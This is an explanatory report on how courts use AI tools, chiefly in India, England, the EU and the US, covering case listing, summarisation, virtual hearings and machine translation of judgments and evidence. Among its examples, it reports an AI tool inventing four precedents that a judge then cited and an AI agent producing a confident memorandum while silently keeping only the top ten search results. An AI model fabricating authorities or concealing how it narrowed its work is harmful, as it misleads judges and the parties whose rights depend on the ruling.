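# Judicial reliance on AI tools and its limits

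## What does AI do in a court, and where does deciding begin?

Courts use artificial intelligence (AI) for jobs that range from checking whether a filed document is complete to drafting parts of a judgment. Most of these jobs fall outside adjudication itself, which means finding the facts, interpreting the law, and deciding a dispute or a sentence with authority. UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, has issued guidelines on AI in courts. A summary by the law firm Marval, *UNESCO Sets Guidelines for AI Use in Courts*, lists the main uses: case management, document search and classification, translation, transcription of hearings, and help with drafting. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) describes a survey of 112 US federal judges in which more than 60 percent had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22 percent used AI weekly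 or daily.

### Three kinds of software

The label "AI" covers technologies that work and fail in different ways. The simplest is rule-based software, which follows instructions a person wrote in advance, such as returning any filing that has no signature. The same input always gives the same output, and anyone who can read the rules can trace a result to its cause. The software fails when it meets a case the author of the rules didn't anticipate.

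In statistical scoring, a developer collects records of past cases whose outcomes are known and fits a formula that links features of each case to its outcome. The formula then gives a number for a new case, such as the probability that a defendant will miss a court date. That number is based on how often similar people in the old records had the same outcome, so any skew in those records carries over into it. The same approach can sort documents. In technology-assisted review, lawyers mark a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software uses their choices to find similar documents in a collection too large to read. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which covers judges in England and Wales, technology-assisted review is now an ordinary part of how parties disclose evidence to each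 other.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that writes, summarises, translates and answers questions. It is trained on enormous quantities of text to predict the next word, or part of a word. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on an LLM. A public chatbot generates the words its model scores as most likely. It does not look answers up in an authoritative legal database, as the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary warns its judges, so it can produce a convincing reference to a case that never existed. Developers try to limit this by attaching a search engine, so that the model composes its answer from documents the search has just retrieved.

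### One case, from filing to judgment

Suppose police in the Indian state of Kerala charge a man with assault after a fight outside a shop. India is a good example because its courts have or plan to have AI tools at nearly every stage of a case. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *India* (2025) lists these tools.

India's Supreme Court and the engineering institute IIT Madras are testing prototypes that find defects in electronic filings and extract the data needed to register a case. Once a case is registered, a court lists it, which means giving it a date and a judge. Plans for e-Courts, the national computerisation programme, include software that schedules hearings and predicts how long cases will run. Nyaay AI, a commercial platform in use at the Supreme Court and 16 of the 25 High Courts, also offers what its founder calls bench allocation, meaning the assignment of cases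 to judges.

A judge then decides whether the man waits for trial at home or in jail. In parts of the United States, the judge would have his risk score at this point, but an Indian judge normally would not.

Kerala's High Court ordered its lower courts to record witness testimony with a speech-to-text tool, Adalat AI, from 1 November 2025, according to Global Voices' *When the judge meets the algorithm*. Witnesses may well speak Malayalam, but the higher courts work in English, so the record needs translating if the case is appealed. The Supreme Court has its own translation software, SUVAS, which it uses mainly to translate its English judgments into regional languages.

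By this stage the case file is long, and SUPACE, a pilot system at the Supreme Court, converts it into searchable text. Its chatbot gives the judge an overview and a chronology, and its word processor lets the judge assemble notes from the extracted material. A government agency has also built a retrieval-based search assistant, of the kind described above, for the Supreme Court's judges to use in legal research. Having an LLM draft the reasons for the judgment would be a small further step, but Kerala's policy forbids this in its lower courts.

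Announcements about AI are more likely to exaggerate what the systems do when they concern verdicts and sentences. India's government has spoken of "robo judges" for petty crime and traffic cases, but the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice describes these as human judges who would use AI to process case information and past orders so that they can reach verdicts faster. South Korea's Supreme Court is going further. Ho and Martin report that it is developing an LLM for sentencing, trained on internal court data, at a cost of more than $7 million.

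The man might also attend some of these hearings from a cell, over video. A virtual hearing is one in which some or all participants attend by video or telephone, and it need not involve AI. In India, video conferencing was part of the e-Courts phase that began in 2015, and AI was part of the phase approved in 2023. In England and Wales, the Ministry of Justice's *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson* (2026) sets out a £17.4 million pilot in which defendants attend their first hearing from a police custody suite by secure video link. The expected saving comes from not driving prisoners around, so it should be credited to video rather than AI. AI can provide captions, transcripts and translation in a virtual hearing, as it can in a physical courtroom.

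### Three levels of reliance

A court can rely on these tools at three levels. The lowest is clerical help, where the software checks, files, transcribes or anonymises, and nobody's rights are supposed to depend on the result. The next is decision support, where a tool gives the judge information, a score, a recommendation or a draft, and the judge formally decides. The highest is machine decision, where the output takes effect as the ruling without a judge's decision. In the assault case, the filing check and the transcript are clerical help, while the summary, the research and any draft reasons are decision support. None of the Indian tools makes a machine decision.

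European Union law makes a similar division. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places heavier duties on "high-risk" systems. Under Annex III, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, these include any system meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. The European Commission gives the example of a system that analyses a case, identifies the applicable law and drafts all or part of the judgment. Recital 61, an explanatory passage of the Act, excludes purely ancillary administrative work, such as anonymising judgments, and states that the final decision must remain human.

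In practice that border is hard to find. Suppose the assault file runs to 900 pages, and on page 640 a neighbour states that the other man threw the first punch. If the software's summary leaves this out, the judge never weighs a claim of self-defence, even though nobody has rejected one. The tool was only supposed to condense the file, but it has changed the facts on which the judge decides.

Ho and Martin asked an AI agent, a model that can search and run programs by itself, to analyse the public comments on a US agency's withdrawal of its environmental regulations. In 18 minutes it found the docket of 88,800 comments, downloaded and worked through more than 500,000 words of them, and produced a structured memorandum with precise citations. When Ho and Martin inspected the agent's steps, they found it had kept only the top ten results of each search. It could therefore have missed an objection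 that only one organisation had raised, and a judge who saw only the memorandum could not have known.

Human assistants also miss things, sometimes more than the tools do. Ho and Martin describe another test, against a 43-page appendix in which Justice Stephen Breyer of the US Supreme Court listed federal offices whose heads the president could remove only for cause. A Stanford research tool recovered 93 percent of his list in under an hour and found at least eight further provisions that plausibly belonged on it. Since clerks' work is also incomplete, the better objection to machine summaries is that the tool selects material out of the judge's sight, through search settings that the finished text does not mention. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary addresses this by requiring judges always to read the underlying documents, which works but takes up much of the time that the summary was supposed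 to save.

Listing can affect how long a defendant spends in jail, although it looks even more clerical than summarising. A courtroom might have ten one-day trials and one ten-day trial waiting. If the software puts the short trials first, the average case waits five days to start. If it puts the long trial first, the average wait is about thirteen days. But new short cases keep arriving, and the shortest-first rule puts each of them ahead of the long trial, which may then wait for months. If its defendant is in custody, he spends those months in jail, though no judge decided that his case should come last.

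Court staff have always made listing choices by hand. Software makes them uniformly across every case in the queue, under a rule that the parties may never see. The European categories fit such software badly. A listing tool does not interpret facts or law, so Annex III does not obviously cover it. But the exemption in *Recital 61* covers only activities "that do not affect the actual administration of justice in individual cases", and a year in the queue surely affects the case. Governments also combine listing with help for judges on the case itself. In England, the Ministry of Justice plans to test AI assistants for Crown Court judges, according to the Scottish Legal News article *England*. The assistants would go through case material, look up the law and identify cases that could go to trial now.

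The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or approve a machine's output before it takes effect. Its protection depends on how carefully that person checks the output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and Global Voices reports scholars' concern that a judge with a heavy workload may follow a suggested precedent or priority without realising it. SUPACE's output is even harder to check, because neither judges nor litigants can find out why the system ranked some precedents above others. Pandit and Zaffar (2026), in *Inside India's courts, AI's growing role sparks concern*, report that a judge in Andhra Pradesh, the human in the loop, ruled on a land dispute by citing four precedents that an AI tool had invented. If a judge signs a draft without reading it, the tool is formally decision support but comes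 close to making the decision. The three levels therefore describe who holds the authority, but they cannot by themselves show how much of the reasoning was the judge's own.

### The pressure to adopt

Workload is also the main reason courts want these tools. India had more than 58 million pending cases in mid-November 2026 (Mohanty, 2026, *7,300 district judiciary posts vacant, 5.8 crore cases pending across India*). Most were in the district and subordinate courts, which had about 49.8 million pending cases in July, compared with 6.4 million in the High Courts and 95,936 in the Supreme Court (Thyagarajan, *26 cases pending in Supreme Court for 30+ years*). More than 81,000 of the lower-court cases were over 30 years old.

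Pandit and Zaffar cite a much-repeated estimate from a 2018 government paper that clearing the backlog in India's courts would take 324 years at the rate of the time. Clearing the 55 million cases they count over 324 years would mean completing about 170,000 a year. The magistrates' courts of England and Wales alone completed 1.46 million cases in 2025. India's courts cannot be that slow, so the estimate is presumably based on the small margin by which completed cases exceeded new ones. It is a good reason to think the backlog will not clear on its own, but it cannot be used to predict how long a particular case will take.

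England and Wales have a far smaller queue, but it has grown quickly. The Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026) shows 80,829 open cases on 30 June 2026 in the Crown Court, which tries the more serious crimes, up from 38,341 at the end of 2019. The magistrates' courts had another 380,230. At the pace of 2025, the Crown Court's open cases amount to about eight and a half months of work, but almost a third had been waiting for a year or longer, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026). In the three months to June, the Crown Court took in 28,234 cases and completed 27,837. Completing about 1.4 percent more would have stopped the queue from growing that quarter, so even modest efficiency gains are attractive to a minister. Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, has named using AI to list cases, holding more virtual hearings, and getting defendants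 to court on time as ways to reduce the backlog.

Software can address only some causes of the delay. A quarter of Crown Court trials in those three months, up from 16 percent in 2019, were "ineffective", meaning they did not go ahead on the day and needed a new date. Better scheduling might help with that. In India, Mohanty counts more than 7,300 vacant posts in the district judiciary and nearly 300 vacant judgeships in the High Courts. S R Singh, a retired High Court judge, blames an appointment process that starts only after a judge has retired and can then take up to three years.

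## Do virtual hearings save time, and do they change outcomes?

Virtual hearings save people the trip to court, but they do not reliably save the court time needed to clear a backlog. Their effect on outcomes seems to depend on who appears by video. A tenant who can join from home is probably less likely to lose a case by missing the hearing. In two large American studies, people in custody did worse by video than in person.

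Courts tried video long before the pandemic. Illinois held bail hearings by videophone in 1972, according to The Markup's *How Fair Is Zoom Justice* (2020), and by 2009 a survey of US pretrial programmes found 57 percent using video for first appearances. India's courts have now held more than 39.7 million virtual hearings, the Singapore judge Xu (2026) told Indian judges in *Technology in the Singapore Judiciary*. That total shows that video works at scale, but not that any case ended sooner, because it counts hearings and a single case can need many.

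GAO's *Immigration Courts* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors, counts nearly 6 million hearings in the US immigration courts in fiscal years 2022 to 2025. Of these, 37 percent were remote. Among hearings for people in detention, 73 percent were remote.

### Whose time does video save?

Virtual hearings reduce travel, sometimes greatly. The immigration court at Fort Snelling covers Minnesota and both Dakotas, and one of its judges told GAO that distance and bad weather keep people from attending. GAO's staff watched a hearing in Tacoma, Washington, where a man joining from Alaska learned that his case belonged with a different judge. He would have wasted the trip if he had attended in person. A Brazilian judge reports in *Technological Requirements for Videoconferencing Judicial Hearings* (2025) that remote hearings have particularly helped distant witnesses, people with limited mobility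 and lawyers who work in several jurisdictions.

Governments save on prisoner transport, which is the main reason detained people appear by video so often. Judges can also travel less. In parts of rural Texas a judge drives between courthouses and may reach some of them only once a month, so a remote hearing can take place weeks earlier.

Ostrom, Douglas and colleagues (2021), in *The Use of Remote Hearings in Texas State Courts*, had 52 judges in eight jurisdictions log their work for three weeks in April 2021. Remote pretrial hearings averaged 70 minutes, 34 percent longer than the 52-minute average for in-person ones. Some judges logged several hearings as one block, so the gap is more reliable than the averages themselves. The averages also give eleven case types equal weight, so contract cases, with only five in-person hearings, count as much as serious felonies. Weighting the types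 by their number of remote hearings widens the gap to about 42 percent.

Smaller studies of child abuse and neglect hearings, which Ostrom and colleagues also describe, found that remote hearings were 39 percent longer in Nevada and 80 percent longer in Utah. The usual explanation in all three states was that people could not log on, lost their connection or struggled to share a document.

The Nevada numbers don't really support this explanation. Technical delays affected 21 percent of remote hearings there and lasted two minutes on average, which adds about 25 seconds to the average remote hearing. That would explain a 39 percent increase only if hearings otherwise lasted about a minute.

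Attendance probably explains more. Texas judges said that fewer cases ended in default (a loss for not turning up) and that more relatives joined family hearings. Hearing from two parents and a foster carer takes a judge much longer than dealing with an absent party. If attendance is the reason, people spent part of the "lost" time putting their case. Another part is wasted because opposing lawyers, who often settle small points in the corridor before an in-person hearing, may not meet at all before one on Zoom. One Texas judge had to negotiate the only unresolved issue in a divorce herself, during the hearing.

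The Minnesota State Court Administrator's Office's *Resources and Practices Time Study* (2024) contradicts the Texas finding. Court staff in 15 counties timed 7,864 hearings, excluding trials, in June 2023. Remote hearings averaged 8 minutes and in-person hearings 9. But state policy favored in-person hearings for complicated matters, so the two averages cover different mixes of cases. In family cases, for example, in-person hearings averaged 50 minutes and remote ones 18, a gap surely due more to the cases than to the format.

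A fairer test is to compare all Minnesota hearings in 2023, when 65 percent were remote, with all those in 2019, when nearly everyone came to court. The average hearing took 8 minutes in 2023 and 7 in 2019, so going remote had almost no effect on length. The most likely reason for the difference from Texas is practice, since Minnesota's staff had had three years to learn, while the Texas judges logged their time about a year into an emergency.

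Minnesota also measured the dead time between hearings, when the court is waiting for people or checking them in. It was 12 minutes per hearing in remote sessions and 16 in person, a difference equal to half the length of an average hearing. In remote sessions where the notice always or almost always told parties to log in 15 minutes early, the dead time was only 5 minutes, compared with 15 where the notice never did. The court saves those ten minutes by making the parties wait instead, which is reasonable if they are waiting at home.

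Even so, saving a few minutes per hearing will not clear a backlog. Dropping the hearing may save more time. Xu explains that judges in Singapore now run some criminal pre-trial conferences in writing, and each side answers when it can.

### Missed hearings

A long trip to court can make tenants more likely to lose an eviction case by default. In Philadelphia, the court told most tenants facing eviction to arrive at 8:45 in the morning, and those who were late could lose by default. Hoffman and Strezhnev, in *Longer trips to court cause evictions*, studied about 200,000 eviction cases there from 2005 to 2021. Nearly 40 percent of tenants defaulted. Each extra hour of travel by public transport raised the chance of default by 3.8 to 8.6 percentage points, depending on the statistical model.

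People with long journeys to court may also be poorer or have harsher landlords, so Hoffman and Strezhnev adjusted for neighbourhood income, rent and race, and compared tenants of the same landlord. The effect of distance remained, and it also appeared in more than 800,000 cases from Harris County, Texas. It disappeared in Philadelphia during the pandemic, when tenants could attend by Zoom. This is the only finding about video, and it is the weakest because the city changed its eviction procedures in other ways at the same time.

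The results from Los Angeles are less encouraging. *Eviction Reduction via Court Policy*, on the law and economics blog counterfictionals, examines August 2017, when the county went from 8 eviction courthouses to 11, which shortened some tenants' journeys and lengthened others'. The effects on default evictions were small and mostly not statistically significant. The Los Angeles and Philadelphia results are compatible if travel is only one of many reasons tenants miss court, as the Philadelphia numbers suggest. Hoffman and Strezhnev estimate that ten-minute journeys for everybody would have prevented 4,000 to 9,000 defaults over the whole period, or between 4 and 10 percent of the total.

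Attending a hearing from home saves people the journey and can also spare them a day's lost wages and the cost of childcare. In Maricopa County, Arizona, failures to appear in eviction cases fell from 40 percent in 2019 to 13 percent in February 2021, according to StateTech's *Judges Observe Increased Participation in Virtual Hearings* (2023). The county told Hoffman and Strezhnev that its default rate had fallen to 12 percent from a normal 20 to 30 percent. The drop is large by either account, but video explains only some of it. The county had also started scheduling only 25 cases an hour, so that a tenant could call in and finish in less than an hour, and pandemic limits on evictions changed which cases reached court. Nobody has worked out how much of the drop is due to video.

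Remote hearings also create a new risk that people will miss court because they cannot connect. An opinion article in CT Mirror (2021) describes tenants in Connecticut who could not log on or get through to the court's telephone line. Even the writers' colleagues waited an hour or more for a call back, much longer than a typical housing hearing, and a tenant could lose her home by default during such a wait. In India, Supreme Court Justice Manmohan has warned that many rural lawyers and litigants still struggle with connections and digital skills, as Live Law's *Using AI In Judiciary Is Not About Creating Robotic Judges; Justice Manmohan* (2025) reports.

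Texas judges thought that most litigants could manage video, and that more people attended remotely than had come in person. So courts can continue holding remote hearings for tenants despite the digital divide, but the divide is a reason to keep the courtroom open as an alternative, lend people equipment somewhere they can reach, and treat a dropped connection more leniently than Philadelphia treated tenants whose buses ran late.

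### Bail by television in Cook County

On 1 June 1999, Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, moved most of its felony bail hearings to closed-circuit television. The defendant sat in a basement room of the courthouse while the judge upstairs set bail, the money that would secure his release before trial. In *Efficiency and Cost*, Diamond, Bowman and colleagues (2010) collected 645,117 of the county's bail decisions from 1991 to 2007. They tested whether the average bail for each month, adjusted for inflation, shifted abruptly from its earlier trend when the televised hearings began.

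It rose by about $21,000, or 51 percent. For six offences the researchers examined separately, the increases ranged from 58 percent for armed robbery to 90 percent for residential burglary.

Homicide and serious sexual assault cases kept their live hearings, so they can serve as a comparison group. Average bail in those cases rose by 13 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance. The estimate is rough because these cases made up less than 3 percent of felonies, but the top of its margin of error is about 31 percent, well below 51 percent.

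It is harder to say which part of the new system raised bail. The video was black and white, with such poor contrast that dark-skinned defendants were hard to see. Defendants who looked at the judge on their monitor seemed to avoid eye contact because they were looking away from the camera. Hearings lasted about 30 seconds. The public defender in the courtroom had never met the client and read out notes that an investigator had taken in a few seconds at the holding pen.

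Some of the rise in bail came from centralisation. In late 1998 the county had moved bail hearings from courts around the city into one building, which then heard 100 to 150 cases a day. But bail jumped in June 1999, months after the move, so centralisation alone is a poor explanation. Television may still have raised bail only because the hearings were already so hurried. The county went back to live hearings in December 2008, during a lawsuit over the system.

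*Impact of Remote Bail Proceedings on Bail Decisions*, a literature review by the Criminal Justice Innovation Lab, found no other relevant US study. Most of the evidence on bail comes from one county's television system from 1999, which is a weak basis for conclusions about modern video links.

### Deportation by video

Eagly (2015), in *Remote Adjudication in Immigration*, compared video and in-person hearings in 153,835 deportation cases that US immigration judges decided in 2011 and 2012. Everyone in the sample was detained throughout, and about a quarter had video hearings. Judges ordered 83 percent of the video group deported and 80 percent of the in-person group.

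Judges did not appear to be harsher towards people on video, since they granted 40 percent of applications for permission to stay in both groups. Outcomes differed because only 7 percent of the video group applied, against 10 percent of the in-person group. Out of 1,000 people in each group, roughly 28 in the video group and 40 in the in-person group won permission to stay. The video group was also less likely to have a lawyer (15 percent against 18).

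Eagly compared video and in-person hearings in eight courts that used both heavily, adjusting for the judge, nationality, type of charge and other factors. The predicted application rate was 4.5 percent by video and 8.6 percent in person. Judges in those courts granted 39 percent of video applications and 44 percent of in-person ones, but that gap was no longer statistically significant after the adjustments.

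Video cases were also faster, averaging 17 days from first hearing to decision, compared with 29 for in-person cases. Only 8 percent of video cases included a full hearing on the merits, compared with 14 percent of in-person cases, so at least some of the time saved came from people not contesting their deportation.

This evidence is observational. Whether a hearing was held by video usually depended on where the detention centre was and which courtrooms had the equipment, so judges were not sending weak cases to video. But a detention centre far from the court may also be far from lawyers, which could reduce applications even when hearings are in person. *Detained Immigration Courts* describes a system that combines heavy use of video with few lawyers, limited public access and targets for speed, and it is hard to isolate the effect of any one of these. The equal success rates are also ambiguous.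 If only people with strong claims applied by video, judges should have granted a larger share of their applications, so an equal rate could mean that judges were somewhat harsher in video hearings.

Later official reviews have not settled the matter. The immigration courts commissioned a 2017 report that advised them to limit video to procedural matters, according to *Use of Video Teleconferences During Immigration Hearings*, a page by the American Immigration Lawyers Association. GAO's 2026 review is much more favourable. The judges and lawyers GAO interviewed thought the benefits outweighed the problems, and its staff saw no technical trouble in 15 of 22 hearings and only minor trouble in the other seven. But GAO did not compare outcomes or interview any immigrants. Eagly is concerned about people who never find a lawyer and never apply, whom the lawyers GAO interviewed would seldom meet.

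### Why might a screen make people give up?

Poor contact with a lawyer is the best-supported explanation for the harm. Diamond and colleagues describe an experiment by Douglas Colbert, Ray Paternoster and Shawn Bushway in which randomly chosen defendants had a lawyer for a bail review by video. Those defendants were more likely to have their bail reduced or to be released without paying. The lawyers had gathered information beforehand, so their preparation may have helped as much as their advocacy. The defendants did better even though they still appeared by video, which suggests that courts can reduce the harm without bringing everyone back to the courtroom.

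A defendant sitting beside his lawyer can also whisper that the prosecutor has a date wrong. A defendant appearing by video from jail needs a private line to do this, and has to interrupt the hearing to use it. Better cameras fix the flicker and lack of eye contact in Cook County's video hearings, but they don't make it easier for a defendant to speak privately with his lawyer.

Disengagement is harder to measure. One immigration judge told Eagly that detainees see "a big, disembodied head on the television" and do not always realise they are in court. Her interviews and courtroom visits suggest that detainees give up because they find video unfair, struggle to present a claim through a screen, and have no family or public in the room. Requests to move a detained person's video case into the courtroom also fell, from 1,227 in 2010 to 289 in 2012, and several lawyers said they had stopped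 asking after a refusal.

### Can a judge see a lie?

Many judges want witnesses in the room because they believe they can judge honesty from demeanour, meaning expression, voice and manner. GAO heard that some immigration judges find credibility easier to assess in person. Justice Manmohan made a related assumption when he argued against machine judges, saying that AI cannot detect coercion in a trembling voice or recognise truth in emotional nuance. A human judge may be able to, but a person's voice may also tremble because they have never been in court before.

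Research on lie detection gives this confidence little support. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) pooled experiments in which more than 24,000 people tried to tell lies from truths without special aids. They were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and they did better with lies they could hear than with lies they could only see. Judges may well do better at trial, where they also have documents and cross-examination, but both work over video.

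A witness's physical presence affects whether people believe them. Diamond and colleagues cite experiments in which mock jurors rated children who testified in person as more honest, accurate and intelligent than children who testified on closed-circuit television. But witnesses can be believed more without being judged more accurately. If a screen makes both truthful and lying children seem less honest, having them testify in person removes that disadvantage but doesn't help the court detect lies.

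I think this is the better argument for live testimony, and it applies most strongly when only one side is on the screen.

A police officer who testifies in person against a defendant who appears by video may have an advantage unrelated to who is telling the truth.

A government lawyer told GAO that when witnesses abroad cannot attend in person, video lets them answer questions instead of only giving written statements. But the judge cannot see the whole room on video. In one hearing GAO staff observed, the judge suspected a man of reading his testimony and paused the hearing until he turned his camera to show there was no paper in front of him.

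### Which hearings suit video?

Texas judges thought the type of hearing mattered more than the type of case when deciding whether to use video. They favoured it for short, limited matters such as setting a trial date, checking a case's progress or approving a divorce on which the couple already agree. The evidence fits that view, since these hearings seldom depend on whether the judge believes someone, and travelling to court can easily take longer than the hearing. Video also suits expert witnesses, and civil litigants who would otherwise not attend, provided they can choose to appear in person instead. Video may save no time in interpreted hearings, because on the immigration courts' system interpreters must wait for each speaker to pause, which can double or triple the hearing's length.

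The same judges preferred to hold jury trials and drug courts in person. Bail hearings and contested deportation cases should also be in person, at least by default, because the person appearing by video is in custody, often has little contact with a lawyer and may be kept in jail or deported. Courts may still need to hold bail hearings by video in an emergency, when the defendant would otherwise have to wait in jail for a hearing.

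England's pilot of first hearings from police custody suites is therefore closer to Cook County's video bail hearings than to a Texas scheduling call. Its equipment will be far better than Cook County's flickering black-and-white monitor. The Ministry of Justice could find out whether better equipment is enough by recording how long each defendant speaks privately with a lawyer and comparing how often courts grant bail by video and in person. In 2010, Diamond and colleagues recommended that kind of measured pilot, after Cook County had run its system for nine years without one.

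## How well does machine translation serve a court?

Machine translation is translation by software, sometimes corrected by a person. Courts can use it fairly safely to publish judgments in more languages, because the original judgment keeps its legal force. It is riskier for evidence, where the judge may decide the case on the software's wording, and riskiest for live speech, where nobody has time to check the translation.

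### What a mistake costs

When a court publishes a Hindi version of an English judgment, the judge has already decided the case. A translation mistake can mislead readers, but the English text still determines what the parties must do, and the court can correct the Hindi later.

Evidence is usually translated the other way, into the judge's language. In the Kerala assault case, the neighbour testifies in Malayalam and the appeal judges read his testimony in English. Malayalam speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence, and the verb does not show whether it was "I", "he" or "they". If the neighbour says the equivalent of "hit first", the translator has to work out from context who hit first. A wrong guess could defeat a claim of self-defence, and the judges would have no reason to suspect the error because the English sentence reads well.

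A machine translation error contributed to the rejection of an Afghan refugee's asylum claim in the United States, according to Andrew Deck's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023), on the news site Rest of World. She had told interviewers that she went through a particular event alone, but an automated tool then changed "I" to "we" in her written statement, and the court rejected her claim because the two accounts did not match. US immigration courts require a translator's signed certificate of accuracy with every translated document, but the certificate only helps if the person signing it has compared the translation with the original.

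Live interpretation software usually turns speech into text, translates the text, and reads the result aloud. Transcription errors carry over into the translation. If transcription and translation each get 95 percent of sentences right, and their errors are independent, about 90 percent of sentences will be correct after both steps, so a witness who gives 200 one-sentence answers would have about 20 of them come out wrong. Human interpreters also make mistakes, but they can stop and ask a witness what she meant.

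### From an English judgment to a Hindi web page

India's courts publish translated judgments on a very large scale. *Towards English–Mizo Legal Machine Translation* (Singh, Boyshana and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Constitution requires the Supreme Court and the High Courts to work in English. The official text is therefore in English even when neither party can read it. However, the High Courts of four states, including Uttar Pradesh, may also use Hindi in their proceedings, according to a government answer to the Parliament of India.

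The Supreme Court launched its translation software, SUVAS (Supreme Court Vidhik Anuvaad Software), in 2019. *Vidhik anuvaad* is Hindi for legal translation. SUVAS turns a judge's English text into a draft in one of 18 Indian languages, according to the Press Information Bureau's *From Digitisation to Intelligence* (2026).

A human "vetter" then corrects the draft. The Allahabad High Court (2026), which serves Uttar Pradesh, recruits retired judges, practising lawyers and law graduates as vetters. Applicants translate one civil and one criminal judgment as a test, and the court pays vetters one rupee per word of the English original. Committees of judges supervise the work. The corrected text goes online free of charge, on the Supreme Court's e-SCR portal or the High Court's website.

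The Delhi High Court adds a disclaimer to Hindi translations of its judgments. Litigants may use the translation only to understand the case in their own language, and the English version governs how the judgment is carried out, the legal news site Bar and Bench reports. If the Hindi gave a tenant 60 days to leave and the English gave her 30, she would have 30. The disclaimer keeps translation errors from changing the judgment, but a tenant who cannot read English could still be misled by them.

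English is likely to keep this status at the Supreme Court. In September 2026, the court rejected a petition for a panel on making Hindi its official language, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SC Rejects PIL Seeking Panel on Hindi as Apex Court’s Official Language* (2026).

In his April 2026 speech, Xu credited SUVAS with translating over 31,000 Supreme Court judgments. That number is out of date. It matches the 2 December 2023 count of 31,184, in which a judgment translated into both Hindi and Tamil is counted twice. A year later there were 36,324 judgments in Hindi and 42,765 translations into 17 other languages, about 79,000 in all, according to the Ministry of Law and Justice's *Use of AI for Translation of Judicial Proceedings* (2024).

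Most of these translations date from after January 2023. That month, more than three years after the launch, the Supreme Court Observer found that translated copies equalled only 6.71 percent of the judgments on the portal. In September 2023 the Chief Justice wanted about 36,000 judgments in Hindi by 26 November, according to a letter to the Delhi District Courts (2023). The courts had 21,908 ready a week after that deadline and 36,302 by September 2024.

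The High Courts also translate their own judgments. In September 2024, nine of them together had 12,629 judgments available in Hindi, according to a reply to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament (2024). By October 2026, the Allahabad High Court alone had 100,000, according to LiveLaw's *Allahabad High Court Makes 1 Lakh Judgments Available In Hindi* (2026).

Which judgments a court translates matters as much as how many. The Allahabad High Court already translated its reportable judgments, the ones it considers worth citing in later cases, but those mostly help lawyers and students. A farmer who has lost a boundary dispute needs the judgment in his own case, which is probably not reportable. LawChakra's *Major Legal Reform* reports that since 17 March 2026 the court has also translated other final judgments of three pages or more, so the farmer's judgment is now covered unless it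 is shorter than that.

### "Leave granted"

Justice K. V. Viswanathan's first judgment at India's Supreme Court opened, as many do, with the words "leave granted". An AI tool translated them into Hindi as "chutti swikriti", which means "holiday approved", according to Bar and Bench's *‘Leave granted’ became ‘Chutti swikriti’* (2026).

In law, "leave" means permission. Someone who loses in a High Court can ask the Supreme Court for special leave to appeal, and the court can refuse without giving reasons. "Leave granted" means the court has accepted the case as a full appeal, which it must then decide in a reasoned judgment.

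Suppose a High Court has ordered a family off its land, and the Supreme Court responds with a short order granting leave to appeal. The family reads in Hindi that a holiday has been approved. They might reasonably conclude that the judges are away and nothing has happened, and accept a poor settlement from their opponent without knowing that their legal position has improved. The mistake would have done less harm in Viswanathan's own judgment, because the rest of the text explained the result.

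The story is credible because the judge describes a translation he read himself, but its details vary. Bar and Bench's *Flip side of AI translation?* reports that he gave the phrase as "chutti sweekaar" when he told the story in court in 2024. According to Desi Kaanoon's *Supreme Court Highlights Errors Of Artificial Intelligence*, a second judge, Justice Gavai, added that "leave granted" is sometimes translated as "vacation approval". Neither judge named the tool, so the story does not show that SUVAS published the mistake or that a vetter missed it.

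That conversation followed a case in which the judges needed English translations of Hindi documents and found several of them wrong. This was the more serious problem, because the judges deciding the case had those documents in front of them. Bad translation also existed before AI. Daksha Legal's *In matters of law, words are of indispensable importance* (2025) records that in October 2025 the Supreme Court complained about the English version of a trial court's judgment, without blaming software, and warned that "every comma has an impact".

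### Why legal language is hard to translate

"Leave" is a term of art, an ordinary word with a special legal meaning. Software trained mostly on text that uses the ordinary meaning will tend to translate it that way. Other legal terms are hard to translate because they are close in meaning to one another. An accused person becomes a convict only after a guilty verdict, so a translation that swaps "accused" and "convict" misstates whether the person has been found guilty.

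Machine translation can also drop a negation. If "the court did not grant bail" becomes "the court did grant bail", the sentence is still fluent, and a reader who sees only the translation cannot tell that anything is missing.

Judgments also have very long sentences. In Singh and colleagues' collection of Indian judgments, English sentences average 22 words, but the longest has 223. Legal writers often put a rule's exception at the end of the sentence, after "provided that". Some translation models cut off text beyond a maximum length, so they can translate the rule and omit the exception.

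Many languages also have little legal text for translation software to learn from. Mizo, which about 830,000 people in India speak, got its alphabet from Christian missionaries, and religious writing still dominates the Mizo text available online. It lacks words for many English legal concepts, so professional translators keep some English words, such as "court" and "affidavit", and use Mizo words for others, such as "accused" and "conviction". Software has to learn which words to keep and which to translate. Assamese has had a similar shortage of legal text, which *AssamLegalTrans* (2026) tries to reduce with more than 55,000 items from court judgments.

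### Measured quality

Researchers usually score translation software with BLEU, which measures how closely its wording matches a human translation of the same text. BLEU takes the share of the software's single words that also appear in the human version, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and combines the results:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here p₁ to p₄ are the four shares, and B is a penalty for output shorter than the human version. An exact copy scores 100.

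A human translator might write "The court did not grant bail to the accused". If the software leaves out "not", it reverses the decision, but all eight of its words match the human version, as do six of its seven pairs, four of its six triples and two of its five runs of four. After the length penalty, its BLEU score is 61 out of 100. "The judge refused the accused bail" has the right meaning but scores zero because it shares no run of three words with the human version. Real tests pool many sentences, which evens out such extremes, but BLEU still favours wording that matches the human version and deducts little for a missing "not".

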